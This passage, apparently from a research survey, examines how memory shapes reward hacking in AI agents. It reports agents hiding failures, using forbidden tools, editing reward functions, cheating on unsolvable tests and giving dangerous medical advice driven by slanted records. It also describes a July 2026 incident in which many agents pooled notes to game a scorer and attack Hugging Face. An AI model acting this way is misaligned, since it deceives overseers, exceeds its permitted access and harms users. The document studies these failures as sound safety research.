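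| Policy | Average apparent return | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Report every failure | 0.625 | 1 |
| Report a failure in the first job, hide one in the second | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Hide a failure only after reporting one | 0.875 | 0.75 |

The last policy depends on whether the first job failed. Without that information, the agent can't get an apparent return above 0.75, even if it can tell which job it is doing. Memory therefore raises the best apparent return. It also raises the true return of the policy that achieves it, because that policy hides fewer failures. Both policies that hide failures still have a lower true return than honest reporting. An agent that can read its own log can follow the last policy without memory.

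### Language models judged by their results

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, tested what happens when language-model agents train on scores that depend mainly on final results. In one task, the agents had to answer questions by searching, but they had access to a forbidden tool that gave the correct answers.

The researchers then added a monitor, a second language model that read the full record of each run and flagged deceptive behavior. A third model checked each flag against the record, and the agent lost points for those it confirmed. The monitor stayed fixed in one version and was trained alongside the agent in another. The table gives the share of runs in which agents used the forbidden tool.

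| Model | Before training | Trained on results | With a fixed monitor | With a trained monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.2% | 99.7% | 48.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.9% | 99.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 100.0% | 24.8% | 0.0% |

With the trained monitor, the agents answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without the tool, compared with 16% to 33% before any training. Agents giving up on the task therefore does not fully explain the drop to zero.

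The fixed monitor saw the same records as the trained one but worked much less well. Li and colleagues explain that agents under a fixed monitor try many phrasings, and training reinforces any deceptive output that gets past the monitor. Seeing the full run was therefore not enough to make a monitor work well. The researchers didn't vary the agents' memory, so the experiment shows that evaluation can create or remove an exploit, but not whether memory would make it more common.

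How much an evaluator misses by looking only at the final product depends on the task. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and uses two language models to judge whether agents took them. The judges agreed that 681 runs contained reward hacking. In 409 of these, at least one judge considered the exploit directly visible in the agent's submission. But in one type of task, all 41 cases on which the judges agreed relied on evidence from the course of the run. The steps they cited covered a median of 52% of the interaction, so checking only a few steps might not have been enough either.

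### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

An algorithm that knows what the evaluator believes can interpret the feedback accordingly. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated installation tasks where ordinary RLHF had failed. The corrected algorithm found the truly best policy in three of them, although they attributed one of these successes to luck.

It failed in a version of the CUDA task because the feedback was ambiguous. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The evaluator's choices therefore reveal only an average value for the two cases, and even unlimited feedback can't rule out a score that greatly overvalues success with suppressed errors.

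An evaluator also can't realistically assign a probability to every possible run. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes the evaluator's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot has grasped a ball. In a 2017 experiment, people watching a video sometimes thought a robot hand was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of it. An algorithm that accounted for this mistake could treat their approval as approval of actual grasping.

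Lang and Forré prove that feedback fully determines the true return if the evaluator's beliefs about different observations are varied enough to separate every combination of features that can occur. They don't assume the return is a sum of single-step rewards, so the proof also covers non-Markov objectives. The result is purely theoretical, and using it would require a good model of the evaluator's beliefs.

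An AI assistant can hide information from a person without gaming its objective. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that shares a human's goals exactly, where each of them sees only part of the situation and acts on everything they have seen so far. The paper proves that the best assistant must sometimes take actions that give the human less information, even when otherwise equivalent actions would give more. This is because the human can learn something more important from which action the assistant chooses.

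In the experiments, the assistant's incentive to obscure what the human sees grew with the amount of private information it had. Memory can add to this information, because the assistant may remember observations that the human never made. An assistant with more memory could therefore have more reason to obscure what the human sees, even if its objective has no flaw to exploit.

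## Whether remembered attempts create exploits or only speed up finding them

An agent usually can't see how its evaluator assigns scores, but if it remembers earlier attempts at a task, it can learn about the scoring from their results. If an agent that starts every attempt afresh would also find an exploit, given more attempts, then memory only speeds up the discovery. If that agent would never find it, memory creates the exploit.

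### Learning while the weights stay fixed

Training changes an agent's behavior by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network responds to its input. An agent with memory can also learn while its weights stay fixed, because its earlier actions and rewards are part of the input to its next decision.

Duan, Schulman and Chen (2016), in *RL²*, trained recurrent networks to learn in this way. Each network received its observations, actions and rewards, and kept its internal state between episodes of the same task. A slow algorithm adjusted the weights over many tasks, while the network's activations did the fast learning within each new task. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) took the same approach. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the fast learning can continue even when the weights are frozen.

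*What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) treats meta reinforcement learning as a problem of partial observability. The agent doesn't know which task it is facing, so the task is a hidden part of the state, and past attempts are evidence about it. Their experiments suggest that the network's activations act as a belief state. The theorem that memory adds nothing doesn't apply, because part of the state is hidden and the agent's memory carries over between episodes.

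Suppose a coding agent gets several attempts at a task. Honest work earns 0.5 points per attempt. One of ten shortcuts fools the grader and earns 1 point, the other nine earn nothing, and the one that works varies from task to task. At first, each shortcut has a 10% chance of working. If three fail, the chance for each of the other seven rises to about 14%.

An agent without memory earns only 0.1 points on average from trying a shortcut, so honest work is its best plan. An agent with memory can try the shortcuts one by one and then repeat the one that works. Whether this pays depends on the number of attempts:

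| Attempts | Expected total, honest work | Expected total, searching and then repeating |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 15.5 |

An agent without memory that picked shortcuts at random would still find the right one in 65% of ten-attempt runs, so in one sense memory only speeds up the search. But an agent without memory loses points by searching, so memory also creates the incentive to search. Training can teach an agent to act on this incentive. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that maximizing reward over several episodes implicitly requires an agent to explore quickly, because it can use its early discoveries in later episodes.

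### A checklist with unfinished items

In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models find exploits by remembering their attempts. In their main task, a user asks the model to check a list of preparations for an expensive training run and record whether they are complete. Some items assigned to the model are unfinished, and it is too late to do them. The model earns 1 point for recording that the list is complete and loses 1 point otherwise, so an honest answer always loses a point.

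In one version of the experiment, the model got a single attempt. In another, it made several attempts in the same context window. After each low-scoring attempt, it saw its reward and a prompt to reflect on how to improve, and the run ended at its first success.

The model gpt-4o-mini never used the exploit in 10,240 single attempts, but used it in 2% of 512 runs with remembered attempts. Rates for the other models, gpt-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, rose from just above 0% to as high as 97%. All four models are now long out of date, and the researchers made only 32 runs with each o1 model.

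Extra attempts alone don't explain the result for gpt-4o-mini. Finding no exploits in 10,240 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03% per attempt. At that rate, a run would need about 69 independent attempts to have a 2% chance of an exploit. In a companion test on several tasks, each gpt-4o-mini run had only ten attempts.

The result also doesn't show that memory created the exploit. On single attempts, gpt-4o used it 0.2% of the time and o1-mini 1.1%, so at least these two models could find it without memory. In the hardest task, where a model could succeed only by editing its own reward function, no model succeeded through remembered attempts alone.

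### What else changed along with memory

McKee-Reid and colleagues changed several things at once. The models with several attempts also learned their rewards and received a prompt to reflect, while the models with a single attempt got neither. The instructions promised high scores for helpful and honest behavior, so losing a point for an honest answer showed the model that the promise was false. A designer could give a memoryless model the same information by stating that reporting an incomplete checklist loses a point.

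The task also pushed models toward the exploit, because a model that kept changing its approach to raise its score could succeed only by cheating. If honest work could also earn full marks, remembering a failure might help a model do that work better.

Another experiment used remembered attempts to produce training data. The researchers collected successful exploits on a series of increasingly serious tasks and trained gpt-4o-mini on them, using the same budget of output tokens with and without memory of earlier attempts. They then tested the models on single attempts. Models trained on data from remembered attempts sometimes edited their own reward function in two of three training runs, while those trained on data from single attempts never did.

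Memory can help a model discover exploits that training then builds into its weights, so the model no longer needs the memory to use them. The evidence for this is limited because two of the three training runs with single attempts stopped early. They produced too few successful exploits to train on, so those models never went through the later tasks.

### When the judge remembers earlier drafts

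An evaluator's memory can also distort scores. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a language model improve college application essays. One copy of the model judged each draft, giving feedback and a score from 1 to 10, and another copy rewrote the essay using the feedback. The two copies repeated this five times for each of 23 essays. Human annotators scored the drafts by the same criteria, and no annotator saw more than one draft from the same sequence.

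With GPT-3.5 as both writer and judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. But another copy of the judge that saw only one draft at a time gave scores close to the human ones. The inflated scores therefore depended on the judge seeing the earlier exchange, not only on flaws in the essays that any copy of the judge would miss.

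The researchers also varied how many earlier rounds each copy could see. When the author and the judge both saw one round, the judge's scores clearly diverged from the human scores, and they diverged more when both saw three. When one copy saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was not statistically significant. The total amount of memory can't explain this pattern, because the two copies together saw more rounds in the unequal settings than when each saw one.

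Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the scoring criteria in the same way. The copy that writes can then make changes that the copy that judges wrongly counts as improvements. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, whose later drafts also improved according to human annotators. The experiment never ran both copies without any history, so it shows the effect of sharing context more clearly than the effect of having memory at all.

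### More submissions, and a way to stop

In ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose altered tests no program can pass without cheating, Zhong and colleagues let agents submit up to ten times, with feedback about failed tests. Compared with a single submission, this raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38% and the average pass rate on the original, solvable tasks from 80% to 83%.

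This is a small increase for so many extra tries. If each submission independently had a 33% chance of cheating successfully, 98% of runs with ten submissions would include at least one successful cheat. Submissions were probably far from independent, because some models and tasks are much more prone to cheating than others. Agents could also run the tests before their first submission, so even those with a single submission could draw on earlier failures. The comparison therefore varied the amount of feedback and history but didn't completely remove either.

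Zhong and colleagues then let agents that found an error in the task request human intervention, which ended the run. The cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Many of the OpenAI models' cheats therefore seem to have come from a setup that repeatedly prompted them for another submission. Memory may still have played a role, because stopping early also prevents more failures from building up in the context.

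Instructions had an even larger effect. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, a strict prompt that told the model to stop if a test was flawed reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. The prompt did not change the model's access to earlier submissions.

### Why an agent that hacks once hacks again

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* describes a newer experiment in which models playing Wordle could win honestly or use a planted hack, which was to read a hidden file containing the answer. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the three models that hacked. Models often found the hack only after several games, then almost always used it again. Looking through the files didn't use up a turn, and the prompt didn't forbid it.

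A high repeat rate can come from selection. Suppose half the runs have a 90% chance of a hack in every game and the other half have no chance, perhaps because of the model or the wording of the prompt. A hack then occurs in 45% of all games, but in 90% of games that follow a hack in the same run, even if the agents remember nothing.

However, this kind of selection doesn't fit the late start. If the agent had a constant 90% chance of hacking each game, its first hack would come after the third game in only one of a thousand runs. A constant chance of 20% would produce many late starts, but the agent would repeat the hack in only 20% of later games. A late start followed by near-certain repetition suggests that something changed during the run. The weights were fixed, so the change was most likely in the context.

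The models' reasoning supports this explanation. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro noted that it had used a decrypted file in the previous game and considered whether that would work again. But the experiment never erased the history between games, so it can't show how often the models would have found the file without that history.

Researchers can remove the selection effect by choosing the history themselves. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inherited Goal Drift*, using a stock-trading simulation. The agent was instructed to maximize profit, but messages pressed it to reduce emissions instead. Most of the models they tested stuck to the profit goal over 30 steps. They then had these models continue from a 30-step history in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from that goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned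 to the profit goal.

This shows that a history of bad behavior can cause more of it in models that behave well on their own. However, the models also inherited GPT-4o-mini's investments. In a related test, several models put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the environmental stocks they had inherited, which raised their drift scores. A fair comparison would give the same investments to a model without the history. The study also measured loyalty to a goal, and following GPT-4o-mini's example didn't earn the models a higher score.

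### Copying an attempt or learning from its score

An agent could repeat an exploit because it remembers that the exploit scored well, or just because the exploit is in its context. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) separated these causes on ordinary coding and science tasks. They compared fresh attempts with ones made after the model saw earlier attempts paired with true, reversed, random or no rewards.

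Showing a model earlier attempts improved its results, but the rewards given for those attempts hardly mattered. Even when the rewards were reversed, so that the worst attempts had the highest scores, Qwen-3.5-9B did much better than with fresh attempts. In a wider test of six models, only 14 of 360 combinations of model and task showed an improvement that depended on correct rewards. In 213 of the 360, the earlier attempts didn't help at all.

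Qwen-3.5-9B also tended to copy programs from its context. It wrote one of the earlier programs 16.3% of the time without seeing them, and 34.3% of the time when it saw them without their rewards. Marking every program as a complete failure, or telling the model to try something different, barely reduced the copying. Moving the best program to the end of the context raised the rate at which the model copied it from 3.0% to 13.2%.

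If exploits work the same way, a model could repeat an exploit even after it stopped working. It would also tend to repeat honest attempts that had failed, which would slow its search for an exploit. Written reflections may counteract this. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the earlier programs with a summary of what had gone wrong, the copying rate fell to about 12%, below the rate without any memory. The reflection prompt in the checklist experiment may have helped models in a similar way, by getting them to make a new plan after a low score.

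Other evidence suggests that rewards matter more. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) found that performance dropped without the rewards or with a shorter history. The two studies used different models, tasks and instructions, and neither measured exploits. Kwon and colleagues also tested only small and mid-range models, and rewards may affect larger ones more.

### When memory gets in the way

Seeing failed attempts can make a model worse at finding anything new. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six small language models on using software tools and repairing programs. After a model saw a failed action and its error message, it became more likely to choose that action again. Among four possible actions, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

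Most of this effect came from the text of the failed action. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgment, 83% of the effect remained. Replacing the failed action with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the failure made the models repeat their own mistakes even more, because a model that always picks its most likely action will do the same thing again in the same context.

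In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang (2026) argues that failed attempts also contaminate later ones in larger systems. On real software repairs, at least one of three attempts succeeded on 81.2% of tasks, compared with the 98.6% predicted if attempts were independent. A model in which errors become 7.1 times as likely after a failed attempt fits the data closely. But differences in task difficulty could produce a similar shortfall, because retrying rarely helps on a task that is far too hard.

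*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model discovered fewer exploits when it had a record of its past ones. The study recreated 32 real regulations as they stood before lawmakers closed certain loopholes, then measured what share of these loopholes a language model could rediscover. With the same total number of attempts, independent sampling found 53.75% of them, while a model that saw a growing list of rules against the loopholes it had already used found 42.81%.

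This comparison holds the number of attempts equal, which McKee-Reid and colleagues did not do. But besides reminding the model of its past attempts, the list banned every strategy that had already worked, and the researchers rejected any plan that broke the new rules. The experiment also measured how many different loopholes the model found, whereas an agent trying to raise its score may need only one. When the researchers also trained the model's weights, it found 61.25% of the loopholes under the same kind of list.

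### An experiment that would isolate memory

A direct test would give every agent the same number of attempts and vary only what it carries from one attempt to the next. Keeping feedback equal is difficult, because erasing the history normally erases the scores too. The solution is to vary the two separately:

| | With earlier scores | Without earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| With earlier attempts | Full history | Attempts only |
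| Without earlier attempts | A short note, such as "reporting an incomplete list loses 1 point" | Fresh start |

McKee-Reid and colleagues compared only the full history with a fresh start. Kwon and colleagues also tested attempts without scores, and Gumaan's experiment nearly covers all four conditions, but these two studies used ordinary tasks. For exploits, the most informative condition still to test is the short note. If agents given the note found as many exploits as agents given the full history, the cause would be knowledge of the scoring, which an agent can get without remembering its attempts. If agents shown the attempts without scores found as many, copying from those attempts would be a better explanation.

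Every agent should also get the same prompt to reflect and the same amount of text to reflect in, even if the experimenter then deletes the reflection. The environment should reset after every attempt, so that files or investments don't serve as a hidden memory. Agents should choose their actions with some randomness, or those with a fresh start would repeat the same attempt. It should be possible to get a full score on the tasks honestly.

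Researchers would have to give the fresh-start agents many more attempts after the main comparison to tell whether memory creates exploits or only speeds up finding them. At gpt-4o's rate of 0.2% per attempt, the agents would need about 350 attempts for an even chance of finding the exploit at least once. If they eventually found it, memory would only have sped up the search. If they didn't, the exploit might depend on memory, although no finite number of failures can prove that they had no chance of finding it.

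Testing whether remembering an exploit makes agents repeat it requires a separate experiment, because agents that find an exploit on their own may already be more inclined to use it. An experimenter could add a successful exploit to the histories of randomly chosen agents and an equally successful honest attempt to the others, then run both groups from the same state of the environment. Reversing the displayed scores for some agents in each group would show whether agents repeat the exploit because it scored well or because it appears in their history.

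## What happens when memory outlasts the task

The theorem that memory adds nothing does not apply to an agent that keeps notes between episodes. Such an agent has no fixed occupancy per episode, because what it does in the tenth episode can depend on what happened in the first nine.

Suppose a delivery robot makes one trip per episode, and a careful trip earns one point. The designer measures only the first trip (the proxy score) but cares about the average of all later trips (the true score). If the robot's memory is empty at the start of every trip, it is careful with the same probability each time, so its two scores are always equal. A robot that counts its trips can be careful on the first and careless on the rest, for a proxy score of 1 and a true score of 0. A forgetful robot that is careful half the time scores 0.5 on both, so the counting robot has the higher proxy score but the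 lower true score.

If both objectives were instead averages over the same ten trips, the counting robot would score 0.1 on each, the same as a forgetful robot that is careful on 10% of its trips. Memory between episodes therefore matters here because the two objectives weight the trips differently.

The theorem applies again if the designer treats the whole series as one long episode, with a state that includes the trip number and anything else that persists. But an agent can then gain by using one trip to set up the next, which is often what the designer wanted to prevent by scoring the trips separately.

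### Incentives that cross from one episode to the next

Suppose the robot vacuum works in daily episodes and earns points for the dirt it picks up that day. Emptying its dustbin onto the floor in the evening earns nothing that day, but if the dirt is still there in the morning, the robot will score higher the next day.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied whether learning algorithms respond to such incentives when the designer doesn't want them to. In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if the behavior would raise performance, and hidden if the algorithm wouldn't learn the behavior even with unlimited capacity and training. Changing the algorithm can reveal a hidden incentive even if the rewards stay the same.

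One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers trained the agent with a discount factor of 0, so each round was in effect a separate episode and the agent should have learned to defect.

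Under ordinary training, the agents did not learn to cooperate. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Cooperating earns a learner one extra point in the next round, which makes it more likely to survive the selection, even though its own training gives it no credit for later rewards.

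These agents had no memory and observed nothing. Each one's policy was a single number, its probability of defecting. The environment stored the previous move, and the selection process compared the results.

The incentive could affect behavior even without selection. In three of five runs with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, the agent cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time despite a discount factor of 0. An agent that tends to repeat its moves mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. It can therefore overestimate how much cooperating earns in the current round.

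Krueger and colleagues reduced the problem by rotating the learners through copies of the environment, so that a different learner received the benefit of each cooperative move. This brought cooperation close to its ordinary level in most settings, but it didn't work well in a simulated news recommender. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and to a greater extent.

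An agent with persistent memory can carry information from one episode to the next, even if the environment resets completely. If it keeps only notes on what scored well, its memory works somewhat like population-based training, because both select behavior by its results over many episodes.

### Experience that favors a shortcut

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how language models act on stored experience. They wrote 40 cases in four scenarios: sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model six past interactions, three successful and three failed, followed by a new request.

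In the customer service scenario, the prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 out of 100. The stored record showed that refunds had succeeded 99.5% of the time and explanations of company policy 2% of the time. When a customer asked what the exchange policy was, Gemini 2.5 Pro refunded the customer's most recent order and cited the success rates as its reason.

The record in a medical case was similar, with a 99% success rate for reassuring the user and 1% for sending them to an emergency room. When a user reported a gunshot wound to the chest, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested rest and deep breathing. Claude Sonnet 4, given a very similar question, told the user to call emergency services and said that safety had to override satisfaction scores.

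None of the seven models gave an unsafe response without memory. With memory, Shao and colleagues report harmful shortcuts in more than 60% of cases for leading models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their counts from one of three runs show that the models differed widely:

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Total out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
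| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |

In this run, GPT-5 took the shortcut in 35% of its cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 58% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 98%. The combined rate was 63%, which is much higher than GPT-5's own rate. A language model judged whether each case involved the shortcut, and human judges disagreed with it on at most two of each model's 40 cases.

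Shao and colleagues suggest that models take the shortcut less often in medicine and finance because the danger in those fields triggers their safety training. The finance results fit this explanation, but GPT-5 took the shortcut in six medical cases and no sales cases.

### Was it the memory or what the memory contained?

The researchers wrote these memories themselves and made up the success rates. In one of the logged successes, a customer asks about the return policy, gets a refund without requesting one, and gives a score of 99. Few real customer service records would favor refunds so strongly.

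The prompt without memory set the same satisfaction target, so the target alone didn't produce the shortcuts. The models also needed information about which actions earned high scores. But every memory tested favored the shortcut, so the comparison can't separate the effect of having a memory from the effect of what it contained. A fairer test would add a third group with a balanced memory, in which explaining the policy often satisfies the customer.

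A fourth group could get the success rates as a plain instruction, with no mention of past interactions. This would probably have much the same effect, since the "memory" was text in the prompt about events the model had never experienced. The slanted content is therefore a more likely cause than its presentation as memory.

How much the models relied on the record also mattered. When the researchers told them to treat the memories as references and decide independently, the average rate of unsafe responses fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

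### How a record can become slanted

In practice, slanted information could still reach an agent through persistent memory. To see whether an agent could build up a slanted record itself, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service, with Qwen2.5-72B playing both the customer and the agent. The agent stored each interaction with its rating, and every ten rounds the researchers tested it on ten queries.

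The agent's behavior was stable until round 60, when its safety fell sharply. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. After that, it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. In such simulations, researchers design the customer who gives the ratings. In one of their published prompts, a sales agent's customer is told to give a high score only if the agent lies about the product. The sharp drop also comes from a single simulation with ten queries per test, so it doesn't show how often such drops happen.

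An agent's memory can also become biased gradually. *TAME* (2026) argues that when an agent keeps whatever scored well, its memory fills with shortcuts, which the agent then retrieves more often in later tasks.

This could happen quickly. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut in 10% of tasks and works honestly in the rest. Shortcuts get a high rating 90% of the time, and honest work does 30% of the time. If the agent stores only the highly rated attempts, 25% of the stored attempts are shortcuts. If it then copies its approach to each task from a random stored attempt, and replaces the store after every round of tasks, the share of shortcuts rises from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% over four rounds.

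The agent in this calculation doesn't plan ahead or look at the ratings when it chooses which attempt to copy. If the store keeps only high-scoring attempts, the indiscriminate copying that Kwon and colleagues observed would be enough to favor whatever the evaluator overrates.

### Newer models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, ran 40 cases in the same four scenarios on 11 newer models. GPT-5.2 went from no unsafe responses in customer service to 100%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave none in any scenario, with or without memory. Averaging the published rates over all 11 models gives:

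| Scenario | Without memory | With memory | With memory and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

In the sales scenario, 10 of the 11 models gave unsafe responses in 40% to 80% of cases even without memory, and stored experience made this worse. In the other three scenarios, the models almost never gave unsafe responses without memory.

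The warning helped some models much more than others. It reduced GPT-5.2's rate in sales from 100% to 0% but left its rate in service at 100%. Two models' rates in sales rose by 20 percentage points each, or two cases out of ten.

These results have the same weakness as the earlier ones, because Liu and colleagues did not test a balanced record. They also don't make clear who wrote the memories. They describe agents that fill their own memory with successful attempts, but also "designed cases" that each come with a list of experiences.

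The effect of a slanted record also depends on a model's training. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, used the benchmark from *Your Agent May Misevolve* to test models before and after self-training, in which a model learns from tasks it sets itself. Qwen3-8B resisted the shortcut in 61.0% of cases before self-training and 34.1% afterward. When a separate language model gave feedback during self-training, the rate was 73.2%. One smaller model improved after self-training, from 53.7% to 58.5%. Self-training changed the models' weights, so these differences don't measure the effect of memory alone.

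These tests cover a narrow range of situations. *MemEvoBench* (2026) is a broader benchmark of contaminated memory, with 36 types of risk in seven domains.

### A coding agent that refused less often

Memory can also weaken an agent's safety training even when the agent isn't gaming its objective. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through 50 software repair problems in three rounds and write down strategies from its attempts. Its success rate on these problems rose from 46% to 60%.

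They then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 99.4% of them without the stored strategies, but only 54.4% with the strategies in its context. The rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

This is a decay in safety rather than an exploit, because nothing in the agent's experience suggested that writing malicious code would earn a higher score. But it shows that memory can make an agent's behavior worse even when nobody has biased its contents, since these strategies came from the agent's own work on ordinary repairs.

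Part of the drop in refusals may come from the prompt, which told the agent with memory to use strategies from earlier successes to complete the current task. A control group given the same instruction, but with unrelated text in place of the memories, would help separate the effect of the instruction from that of the memories. Telling the agent that its memories were only for reference raised refusals to 66.9%, and its success rate on the repair problems stayed at 60%.

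A smaller experiment tested something closer to gaming. Researchers gave models tasks that required a tool, broke the tool, and checked whether the models made up a result. When the models had a memory of about 1,300 earlier plans, the rate of made-up results rose from 60% to 70% for GPT-4.1 and from 63.3% to 73.3% for Qwen3-Coder-480B. Each increase is only three cases out of 30, so chance could easily explain it.

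### A shared record in the July 2026 incident

Agents can also use records that other agents wrote. In July 2026, while OpenAI was running agents on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym, many of them began pooling what they had learned about it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the case on behalf of the evaluator METR and the safety research group Redwood Research.

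About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. Many had tasks that, by mistake, had no solution, and they looked for a general way to get the automated scorer to pass them. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The record outlasted individual runs. Agents that OpenAI launched on July 10 and 11 joined a record started on July 8, and the agent that started it passed its research on to a later agent with the same task. Some agents, including ones with little budget left, risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help the others. As in the game against one's past self, one run bore the burden while others benefited, but here the runs belonged to different agents.

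Within hours, the agents had found a general way to produce the required answers without solving the tasks. But pooling their findings also spread a mistaken belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answers, so much of their later work went into defeating a check that OpenAI hadn't set up.

Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. They base this on the records, not on a comparison with agents that lacked the shared record. Many of the agents were also running at the same time and used the record to communicate live as well as to store memory, so it is impossible to tell from this case how much each use contributed.

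According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents first left notes for one another during training in May. On July 5, OpenAI took offline the service that held those notes, but agents started a new record three days later. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and disclosed the incident on July 21.

The research model behind most of the activity had trained while the earlier record was in use. It may have learned to look for such records and add to them. If so, the habit would have remained in its weights after the notes were gone.

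## How remembering other agents' behavior widens the possible outcomes

In the July 2026 incident, agents used a shared record to help one another. An agent that remembers how others have behaved can also reward or punish them for it. If the others expect this, they may act differently from the start, so memory can lead to outcomes that agents without memory could not sustain.

### When a threat of punishment works

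The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* gives the most common payoffs:

| Player's move | Points if the other cooperates | Points if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Repeating the game doesn't change this if neither player remembers anything, because a move in one round can't affect what the other player does in later rounds. Both players therefore defect and earn 1 point each per round, although they would earn 3 each if both cooperated.

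Now suppose each player cooperates until someone defects, and then defects forever. This rule, known as grim trigger, takes one bit of memory. A player who faces it can keep cooperating for 3 points per round, or defect for 5 points now and 1 point in every later round. With a discount factor of γ, cooperating is at least as good if

3 / (1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ / (1 − γ),

which holds when γ is at least 1/2. If γ is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting 14, so the threat works. If γ is 0.3, cooperating is worth 4.3 and defecting 5.4, so it fails.

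The threat also fails if both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both players defect whatever happened before. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that cooperation becomes feasible when players can't predict how many times they will play.

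Two grim-trigger players cooperate in every round, so they have the same occupancies as two memoryless players who always cooperate. But the memoryless pair is not stable, because if γ is 0.9, a player who always defects against an opponent who always cooperates earns 50 points, compared with 30 for cooperating. The theorem that memory adds nothing relies on matching what agents actually do, so it doesn't account for the grim-trigger threat, which depends on what they would do after a defection that never happens.

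### The folk theorem

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. According to the folk theorem, if two sufficiently patient players remember past moves in a repeated game, an equilibrium can produce any pair of average scores that is possible in the game and gives each player more than it could guarantee itself.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself 1 point per round by always defecting. Mutual cooperation, with 3 points each, is therefore one possible equilibrium, but so are much less equal arrangements. Suppose both players cooperate in odd rounds and only the second cooperates in even rounds, so they average 4 and 1.5 points. The second player accepts this if the alternative is 1 point per round forever.

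Permanent mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, therefore call this "an existence theory, not a selection theory", meaning that it shows which outcomes players can sustain but not which one they will reach.

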